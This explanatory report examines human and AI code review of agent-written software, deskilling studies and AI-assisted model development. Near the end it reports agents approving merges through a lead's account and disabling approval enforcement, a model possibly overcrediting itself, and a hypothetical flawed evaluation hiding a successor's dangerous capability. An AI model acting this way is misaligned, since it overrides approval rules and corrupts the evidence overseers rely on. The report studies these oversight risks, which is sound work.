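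*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) repeated the analysis with controls for date and pull request size, and still found that approval rose with experience. The control for date is weaker than it sounds because experience and date rise together. A reviewer's hundredth review always comes later than their tenth, when the agents may be better. The median reviewer in *Habituation at the Gate* did only 17 reviews, so a statistical model can hardly separate the effect of experience from that of date.

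In contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for pull requests by humans. Both findings may be right, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anybody reviewed a change, while *Habituation at the Gate* measures how people reviewed it. A project could start requiring review of every agent's change while its reviewers became quicker to approve.

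The result also depends on whether the developer who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person who examined the change in about 40% of agents' pull requests, compared with about 22% for the equivalent situation with human pull requests. If that developer counts, agents' code gets more independent review than human code, and if not, it gets less. In the invoicing example, the developer who asked for discounts would be checking whether the agent did what they asked, and might not know about the rounding rule either.

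In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. But 58% said that they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check whether the code runs and passes its tests. A reviewer who understood only the intent of the invoicing change would know that it adds discounts, but not how it rounds them.

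The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, benefits if people find manual review inadequate, and only 325 of the 377 respondents finished the questionnaire. In the survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look, which may be its most worrying result for oversight.

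## Losing the knowledge needed to check

A reviewer who gives a change their full attention can still approve a serious fault because they don't know enough to recognise it. The catch rate depends on knowledge as well as attention:

catch rate = share of faults the reviewer properly looks at × share of those they recognise

A reviewer who properly examines 90% of the faults and recognises two-thirds of those catches 60% of all faults. If they later recognise only 40% of the faults they examine, they catch 36%, and properly examining every fault would raise that only to 40%.

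Suppose an agent writes code that reads a customer's credit balance, subtracts the price of an order and saves the result. If two orders arrive at once, both may read the same balance, and the customer pays for only one. A developer who has always left such bugs to an agent may never have learned to ask what happens when two requests overlap. A developer who fixed several of them years ago may still spot the problem, but more slowly or only with a reminder.

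General skill doesn't help with a company's unwritten rules, such as how to round invoices. People used to learn these rules by working on the code, so if agents do most of that work, even an excellent engineer may not know them.

### Skills never learned

The best-known experiment on learning is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). It involved 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks and was told to work as fast as possible, then took a quiz without AI.

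Anthropic, where Tamkin works, summarises the result as average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 out of 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant saved.

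The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three, compared with one for people using AI, and more of their errors involved ideas specific to Trio. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors on their own taught people to debug. This is plausible, but they had not planned to compare question types, and each type had only a few questions.

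Watching the screen recordings, they sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
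| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. So using an assistant doesn't have to prevent learning. The people who asked only about concepts took just a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But participants chose their own pattern, and stronger programmers may have been more inclined to ask about concepts and would perhaps have scored well anyway. Each pattern also had only two to seven people, so the exact scores are unreliable.

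The experiment tested how much people remembered minutes after encountering something new. It did not test whether experts lose skills they already have, or whether the gap would persist after months of using Trio at work. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience.

The participants also used a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people can be even less involved in the work.

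### Code that nobody knows

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, but they measured how well people understood their own program, not what they had learned in general. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know they would later be asked questions about their program.

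The students with the agent built better games in less time but understood them much less. They could review each edit and read a summary of what the agent had done, but this didn't make up for not writing the code. Those who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least.

With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as students who knew a lot, but they still understood it less. A team lead who sees only finished work would struggle to tell which students could safely review the next change. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between test results and understanding in two of ten developers. One passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, while the other passed 31 and explained it well.

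In the final task, the students had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. The adjustment is debatable because the better first versions were a benefit of using the agent. For a developer, starting from better code may more than make up for understanding it less well.

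The most direct evidence on how many faults developers catch comes from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Its 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java alone and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted small logic faults in both, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written alone than in the code written with the assistant, and finished the search 20% faster. At that rate, someone who finds 60 of 100 faults in their own code would find about 54 in code written with the assistant.

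All the participants were looking for faults, so inattention probably doesn't explain the gap. However, people could spot some faults in their own code by remembering that they had typed something else. Developers can't catch the assistant's original mistakes this way, because they have only seen the faulty version. People also forget their own code, so the advantage may shrink after six months.

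Smaller studies are less consistent. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. In another, with 15 people working on existing code, an assistant improved performance but not understanding. However, participants who frequently verified its output understood the code much better.

A team can keep enough knowledge even if some members have little. According to *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), no single person had to understand a whole system, but a team needs enough shared understanding to change it safely. The paper calls the erosion of that understanding "cognitive debt". Oversight can fail when each reviewer assumes a colleague knows the part they don't. For example, a developer might leave the invoicing code to an agent, and a colleague might approve it because the developer seems to know invoicing.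 Nobody then knows how the code rounds amounts.

Some teams make this choice knowingly. Practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described running generated code and moving on if it worked, leaving understanding it for later. They also described agents adding new logic on top of old code instead of reorganising it, which makes the code harder to understand later. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) points out that a lack of understanding can go unnoticed as long as the tests pass and the product ships. Code review reveals it only if reviewers ask about the reasoning behind a change as well as what the code does.

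### Skills that fade

To learn whether experts lose a skill, researchers need to measure their unaided performance before and after they start using AI. The best-known study to do this, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel).

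In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It was on some days and off on others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

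This detection rate doesn't measure how often doctors found an adenoma when a patient had one, because nobody knows how many patients had one that the doctor missed. If 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods, for example, doctors went from finding one in 71% of those patients to finding one in 56%. If fewer patients had one in the second period, the doctors may have been as good at finding them as before.

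The two groups of patients may well have differed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but could not account for any other differences. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have tired or hurried the doctors. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which would happen if those high rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, though these were rare.

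Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor who expects the software to mark growths may search the image less actively, even when the software is off. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when a tool reliably handles one part of the examination, doctors may sensibly shift their effort to other parts. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle the question.

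A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using similar software. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the percentages below are not directly comparable between countries.

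| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days without AI in the same months |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after the AI period ended |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after the AI period ended |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But their own result is too imprecise to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout, which could have hidden some harm.

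Like the Polish doctors, most developers keep using AI while also being expected to judge some things without it. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the doctors' software took over spotting growths, the same skill the researchers measured. Coding agents take over writing and debugging, but developers may get more practice than ever at reading code. The small gap on code-reading questions in the Trio experiment is mildly reassuring, although that experiment tested learning rather than the loss of existing skills.

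There is much less evidence on experienced programmers, and it comes mainly from surveys and interviews in which they describe their own skills. Apparently, no one has yet published an equivalent study, testing how well professionals find planted faults without AI before and after a year of working with agents. Such a study would be hard to run now. In a recent experiment, METR struggled to find developers willing to do half their work without AI, and those who refuse may be the ones whose skills have faded most.

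### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic, which interviewed its own staff in 2025, describes a "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but may lose those skills by using it. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators in 1983.

One employee worried that if their skills faded, they would lose the ability to use AI safely on tasks they cared about. This concerned them more than losing the skills themselves. An engineer said that people who debug a hard problem by hand learn how the system works, partly by reading documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, and that they learn less of this when Claude takes them straight to the problem. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now has to ask the AI.

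Some engineers occasionally do a task by hand to stay sharp, even when they know Claude could do it. One senior engineer was fairly relaxed about this because they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing the work "the hard way". They thought they would have needed to make a deliberate effort to keep learning if they were earlier in their career. A commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* calls this a Catch-22 because using AI well takes experience, but engineers used to gain that experience by doing the work that AI now does.

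Knowledge also passes between colleagues less often. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now go to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff ask for help less, but thought the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. Junior developers may learn a programming language faster this way but still miss things only a colleague could tell them, such as why their company rounds invoices a certain way.

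Other staff were unconcerned. One said AI had sped up their learning because they could test more ideas. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and believed they could still write critical code well. A third said their engineering skills were fading, but that they no longer needed them and could recover them if they ever did. A fourth objected that worrying about getting "rusty" assumes coding will go back to the way it was, which they did not expect.

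The last two may be right about writing code, but their argument is weaker for checking it. Developers who have to write a program by hand find out immediately if they have forgotten how, but those who overlook a fault in an agent's code usually get no signal that they need to relearn how to check it. They also need that skill now, while agents are writing most of the code.

These remarks don't measure anyone's skill. People may not notice their own skills declining, and the doctors in Poland had no obvious way to notice it.

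### The comparison with higher-level languages

Programmers have given up low-level skills before. Early programmers wrote instructions for a particular machine and managed its memory by hand. Higher-level languages automated most of this work, and few programmers today could do it well. Some of Anthropic's staff see coding agents as the next step, with English as the programming language. One was glad to have learned how to build basic data structures by hand but didn't miss doing it. Another pointed out that the earlier change left most engineers without a deep understanding of memory.

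The comparison with compilers is fair in one respect, because losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it. Programmers stopped reading machine code because they no longer had to check it. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, follows the rules of the language, so a programmer can work out from the source what the program will do. Compiler bugs are rare, and thousands of people use the same compiler and can report them.

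An English request describes a program much less completely than source code does. "Add discounts to the invoices" doesn't specify how to round, so the agent has to choose, and it might choose differently next time. The developer can find out what it chose only by reading the code, testing that exact case, or asking the agent and trusting its answer. Developers could stop reading machine code because source code fully described the program. So far, nothing they write for an agent describes the program fully enough to let them stop reading source code. Detailed specifications and tests might come closer, but somebody would still have to notice that rounding belongs in them.

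Some evidence suggests that people need coding skills less than they used to. In Anthropic's analysis of expertise in Claude Code sessions, people in software occupations reached a verified success in 34% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Knowledge of the task mattered more. Across all sessions, people Claude rated as novices at the task reached a verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28–33% for those it rated intermediate or better.

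These figures measure whether people got what they asked for, not whether they caught hidden faults. Evidence of success could include the user's own confirmation. An accountant who has never programmed might notice incorrect rounding on the first invoice that a software engineer new to the company would miss. But if the same code change also let customers open each other's invoices, the accountant could confirm that everything worked without noticing that fault.

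## Handing the checking to other models

People often lack the time to read agents' code, and sometimes the knowledge to judge it, so many companies now have other models read it. Almost half the respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. One of the most detailed accounts, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026), comes from the team that builds Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90% of the code.

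### From the author's machine to the users

Suppose an engineer on the team asks Claude to change how the program retries a failed download. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code). A second agent then reviews the diff without access to the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. Most of the reviewing now happens at this stage.

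After the engineer opens the pull request, automated checks run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each reported bug. According to the publisher O'Reilly, Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, has said that five to ten agents do this work, each with a slightly different task. A separate review covers security problems. The engineer can't merge the change while either review has an open finding.

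A classifier then rates the risk of the change and sets the number of people who must approve it, from zero to two. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the automated checks always need a person's approval, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's critique of the process (paddo, 2026).

The checks run again on the latest shared code, since colleagues may have merged other changes in the meantime. New features start behind a flag, a switch that lets the team turn them off quickly. Anthropic's employees get the new version first, then customers who have chosen the latest release, then everyone else. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, fix the code or revert the change.

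After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team limited the reviewer to three rounds. It then returns the change to the author to rethink. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also mentions a reviewer that focused mostly on code that predated the change. The team turns each past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises its score on these tests.

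People's role in checking code has shrunk quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic said its AI reviewer would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". By October, the Claude Code team did not require a person to check changes in its lowest risk tier. In November, Anthropic released a similar process for customers. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes its three agents. One finds bugs, one deals with review comments and failed checks, and one, still in beta, handles approvals. An author who steps away may return to find that an agent has already changed the code in response to a review.

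### At most one human

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, without an increase in reverts or incidents. That human can be the author, in which case no other person looks at the change before it merges. *From Peer Review to Self-Review* calls this an epistemic problem, because the person who framed the task and took part in the main decisions also has to judge the assumptions behind them. However, the author already knows what changed and why, which a colleague would first have to work out.

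Wang and co-authors argue that asking whether a human read the code is an imprecise way to ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it. They also note that changes merged per day in Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, which was more than colleagues could have read line by line.

Wu told the O'Reilly audience that the team also relies on authors to own their changes from start to finish, including bugs that appear after release, and not to depend on colleagues to catch mistakes. Otherwise, she said, junior engineers would submit large numbers of AI-generated changes and overwhelm senior engineers. Ownership should make authors more careful, because the person who decides how much to check also faces more of the consequences of a missed fault. But it can't help an author notice a fault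 that comes from their own misunderstanding of the task.

### Fewer reverts per change, but more reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. On round figures, the total number of reverts still rose by about a fifth:

2 × 0.6 = 1.2

For example, a team that merged 1,000 changes and reverted 5% would have 50 reverts. With 2,000 changes and a 3% revert rate, it would have 60. When the number of changes doubles, the revert rate must halve for the total to stay the same. Anthropic published both figures as "more than", so the true total could have risen more than this or fallen slightly.

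The team uses revert and incident rates as its safeguard, so it could meet its goal even if its users ran into more faults than before. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much useful work the extra changes contained.

The lower rate may be due to newer models writing better code rather than to the review process. *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, suggests that the team may have become better at choosing low-risk work for agents, or that flags absorb some failures. An engineer who turns off a broken feature's flag leaves the merged code in place, so the failure may not appear as a revert. The figures are good evidence that cutting human review did not cause a wave of obvious failures within four months, but they don't measure how many subtle faults got through.

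### How much a second check adds

Wang and co-authors describe the process as a series of layers, each of which catches some problems and misses others. The layers work better together when they miss different problems.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and only 1% of all faults get past both. Now suppose that half of what the first check misses is invisible to the second. That half, 5% of all faults, gets through whatever happens. The second check catches 90% of the other half, so a further 0.5% gets through, for a total of 5.5%. In general, if each check misses a share *m* of the faults it could see, and a share *s* of the first check's misses is invisible to the second,

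faults let through = *m* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

Adding more checks with the same blind spot hardly helps:

| Number of checks | Let through if errors are independent | Let through if half of the first check's misses are invisible to all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% |

Halving the share of detectable faults that the second check misses would lower the 5.5% only to 5.25%, while reducing the shared blind spot from a half to a quarter would lower it to 3.25%. A team with money for one improvement should therefore usually look for a second check that misses different faults from the first, even if it is no more accurate overall.

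Voting does not remove a shared blind spot either, because the voters only judge bugs that another agent has reported and can't add one that every agent missed. They can discard false alarms, which saves the author time, but they might also vote down a correct report if they share the author's misunderstanding.

Models seem to misunderstand tasks in the same way repeatedly. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites work by Richter and Papadakis in which models given ambiguous instructions settled on the same incorrect reading of a task. In the invoicing example, if Claude tends to interpret the instructions as rounding each line, ten Claude reviewers may all see nothing unusual in that choice.

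Some of the team's layers fail differently from a model reading code. Whether a build fails doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, and an employee who uses a new feature may notice it behaving oddly. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends tests that don't share the biases of the agent that wrote the code. In a property test, somebody states a rule that must always hold, such as "an account balance never becomes negative", and software generates thousands of inputs to try to break the rule. In a differential test, the old and new versions process the same inputs, and any difference in the results needs an explanation.

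A differential test could catch the rounding mistake even though nobody had written the rule down. If the new code also rounds each line on invoices without discounts, last month's invoices would come out a few cents different, and somebody would have to ask why. A property test would catch the mistake only if someone had thought to state the rule.

Reviewers can also differ in the evidence they use. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios. Different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. This suggests that adding another company's model is of limited use if it reads only what the first model read.

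### Claude reviewing Claude

*Claude Reviewing Claude* criticizes the team's process mainly because every AI reviewer belongs to the same model family as the AI that wrote the code. The developer's own tests replay real changes, and one version of Claude failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed both every time. An OpenAI model repeatedly made a different mistake that a Claude model never made in 80 runs. All the models failed on one of the changes.

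The developer has another company's model review changes after Claude, and checked five weeks of logs from September and October 2026. In 51 cases, the second model had reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, it reported at least one bug that Claude accepted as real, and in 29, at least one of those bugs was serious. One serious bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let users read each other's files. Claude rejected about a quarter of the reported bugs. It could evidently recognise the serious bugs when another model pointed them out, so its problem was finding them.

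This is a small personal record, and it is weaker evidence than "29 of 51" suggests. Some of the 51 reviews covered the same change, and the serious bugs came from only about ten changes. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29. Claude had reviewed at a medium effort setting, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The log also doesn't show what a second review by Claude would have found, which is the most important comparison.

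Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, made that comparison using 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced all 30 pieces. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then reviewed the work without seeing the original request.

| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
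|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Two by Claude | 64 |
| One by each | 85 |

A second review by Claude found 8 more errors, while one by GPT-5.4 found 29 more. But the two models tended to miss the same errors. Together they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent, and they still missed 65.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and a mixed pair of reviews found 82, a gap that could be due to chance. The results also varied widely between runs. Claude found 56 errors in its best run, which is the one the table uses, and 29 in its worst. A program matched the reviewers' reports to the planted errors, and Song has no raw output from Claude's reviews to check those matches against.

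The same experiment casts some doubt on whether a fresh context helps. Claude reviewed its work about as well in the session where it had done the work as in a new one, although the new session also lacked the original request. A second round of review in the original session did clearly worse than a single review in a new one, which supports the Claude Code team's decision to cap the number of rounds.

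In another controlled study, the better reviewer was sometimes the author. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and submitted either the original or a corrected version. The table gives the share of submitted programs that passed hidden tests:

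| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it fixed three of its ten failures and broke three working programs. Codex also fixed three of Claude's failures, but it broke 13 working programs, some by rewriting them from scratch. Codex's own solutions improved whichever model reviewed them. A second model therefore helps only if it is good enough. Ten failures are too few to show whether Codex could detect problems that Claude could not.

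These reviewers had to hand in a finished program. A reviewer that only reports bugs can't break anything itself, and a team that reruns its tests would notice some of the damage. The risk returns when agents fix whatever a review finds, as they do in the process Anthropic now offers customers.

Both studies used models older than those the Claude Code team had by October. They make the criticism plausible, since reviews by the same model overlap more than reviews by two different models. But they don't support a general rule that a different model is better, and neither tested a process with as many other layers of checking as the team's.

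### Trusting the reviewer

AI review may also change how people read the code. Wu told the O'Reilly audience that for most pull requests, the human reviewer skims for obvious problems and violations of design principles, and assumes the AI reviewers have checked whether the code works. This may be a sensible division of labour. Wu described a change to encryption code in which an agent found a serious bug in neighbouring code that a person would probably have missed.

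A reviewer who assumes that the code works will rarely notice if the AI reviewers get worse. Bainbridge described the same problem with operators who rely on an alarm and may not notice when it breaks. AI comments may also narrow where people look. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments mostly stayed on the lines it had flagged.

The team's test cases partly address this problem. If an update makes the AI reviewer miss a kind of bug that once caused an incident, its score on those cases should fall. But the cases come from faults that somebody eventually noticed, so missing a kind of bug that has never caused a visible incident won't affect the score.

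The risk classifier matters even more, because it determines whether anyone reviews a change. Anthropic's classifier for agents' actions caught 89% of planted dangerous commands, which is good but would still leave many misses at high volume. A comparable miss here would be a change that looks minor but alters old code that much else depends on. If the classifier puts that change in the lowest tier, no person has to approve it.

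Staff describe trusting Claude more with each model. In an interview on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, a member of the Claude Code team said they used to tell Claude "no" frequently and ask whether it had checked a particular file, but now delegate much more. This greater trust may be justified because the model is better, but the team also gets less of the evidence that used to come from challenging Claude's answers.

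Even the rule that an agent's approval doesn't count as a person's can fail. *Who Approved This* (2026) examined 12 weeks of work at a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each merge. Of the 263 merges under this rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The platform recorded each as an ordinary approval by the lead, so no one can tell from the records who made the decision. Agents also switched off enforcement of the rule for individual merges. The study covers one small company, but any team whose agents can use a person's account has the same weakness.

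### Whether anyone needs to understand the whole

AI reviewers can find many faults, but they don't spread knowledge of the code through a team as human review does. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani explained that teams used to learn how a system fits together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. This worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it.

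In Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer describes what they lost when their team recently began to merge changes on an AI tool's approval alone. Reviewing had been one of their favourite parts of the job, as a way to learn unfamiliar parts of the system and to practise explaining technical preferences.

The Claude Code team replies that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase and that "we don't think anyone needs to" (quoted in claudenews, 2026, *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*). The team says Claude can explain any part when someone needs it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* similarly advises engineers who want to know who made a change to first work out what they really need, such as the cause of a fault or the reason for a decision, and see whether Claude can answer that directly.

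The first half of the reply is hard to dispute, since large systems were too big for any one person to remember long before coding agents existed. An explanation on demand can also be better than a colleague's recollection, especially if the colleague has left. But claudenews fairly distinguishes between usually getting by without a complete mental model and nobody needing one.

Explanations on demand also help only people who know what to ask. If an engineer asks how the invoicing code rounds, Claude can read the code and correctly answer that it rounds each line. But it can't tell the engineer that this is wrong if the company's rule is unwritten and only a colleague knows it. An engineer who had learned the rule by reviewing earlier changes would not need to ask whether the rounding was right.

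In the O'Reilly account, Wu said engineers are still expected, for now, to understand every line an agent creates for them, so that they can prevent unknown security holes and respond quickly to incidents. Engineers can meet this expectation without anyone understanding the whole codebase. But it makes the team rely heavily on each change's author, because a colleague who only skims the change won't be able to step in when the author is on holiday.

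Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* says that when teams adopt this kind of review, people should shift their attention to the higher-level questions of whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. Judging the risk requires knowing what else depends on the changed code, and engineers used to learn much of that by reviewing each other's work.

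## Using a model to build and judge its successor

At a company that trains models, a fault an engineer overlooks can affect the next model, which engineers will then use to build and check the one after it. To catch such faults, engineers need to be willing to doubt the current model's output and judge it on evidence the model did not supply.

### How much work the companies delegate

Each company publishes its own measures. Anthropic's latest code figure comes from its October 2026 securities filing, reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), and the starting figure comes from the website VibeCodeHQ. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure for research and development. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's *Research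 acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Google DeepMind's figure comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

| Company | What it counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 90% in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
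| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished unaided | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | | About 88%, reported in October 2026 |

Anthropic's 90% and Google DeepMind's 88% could both be true of the same team, because the first is the share of code that AI wrote and the second is the share of changes that needed a person. If an agent writes all the code for 100 changes and a person redirects it in 88 of them, the figures would be 100% and 88%. Neither figure measures how closely anyone checked the result. A one-line correction and a day of rewriting both count as a human contribution.

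The 26% is closer to a measure of delegation. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they take. According to The Rundown AI, the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the model helps measure how much the company depends on it. If Claude's ratings tend to credit it with tasks that a person rescued, the true share is lower. A constant bias of that kind couldn't explain the rise from under 1% to 26%, but it would make the 26% figure itself unreliable.

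For *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI also used AI to judge its agents. An "agentic classifier" decided which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks may also be the most likely to contain a hidden fault.

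OpenAI changed its method for the November figures and cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers have learned to delegate the tasks agents do well, part of the rise reflects better-calibrated trust. They have good reason to be selective, since OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

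People still intervene often. In the September report, they did so at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But they have much more to supervise than before. By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday, and one who spent a quarter of the day checking would have about 21 minutes.

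### Where the model enters its own assessment

OpenAI describes how an idea gets into a new model. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the software that tests it at scale, watch the training run for bugs and misaligned behaviour, and then add the idea to the main model. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents more in every category of research work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. Agents did very little high-level planning. People still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model, but the evidence for those decisions increasingly came from agents' work.

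That evidence can be wrong without any deception. Suppose a company plans to add safeguards if its next model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. The current model wrote the test program, which stops any attempt that reaches one hour and counts it as a failure. Given two hours, the next model would succeed in 40 of 100 attempts, but 25 of those successes would take more than an hour, so the program reports 15%. When an engineer asks the current model why the score is so low, it answers, plausibly, that its successor struggles with long tasks. The program runs without errors, the explanation fits the score, and the company doesn't add the safeguards.

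Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that staff used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results, partly because they were short of time. The system card acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

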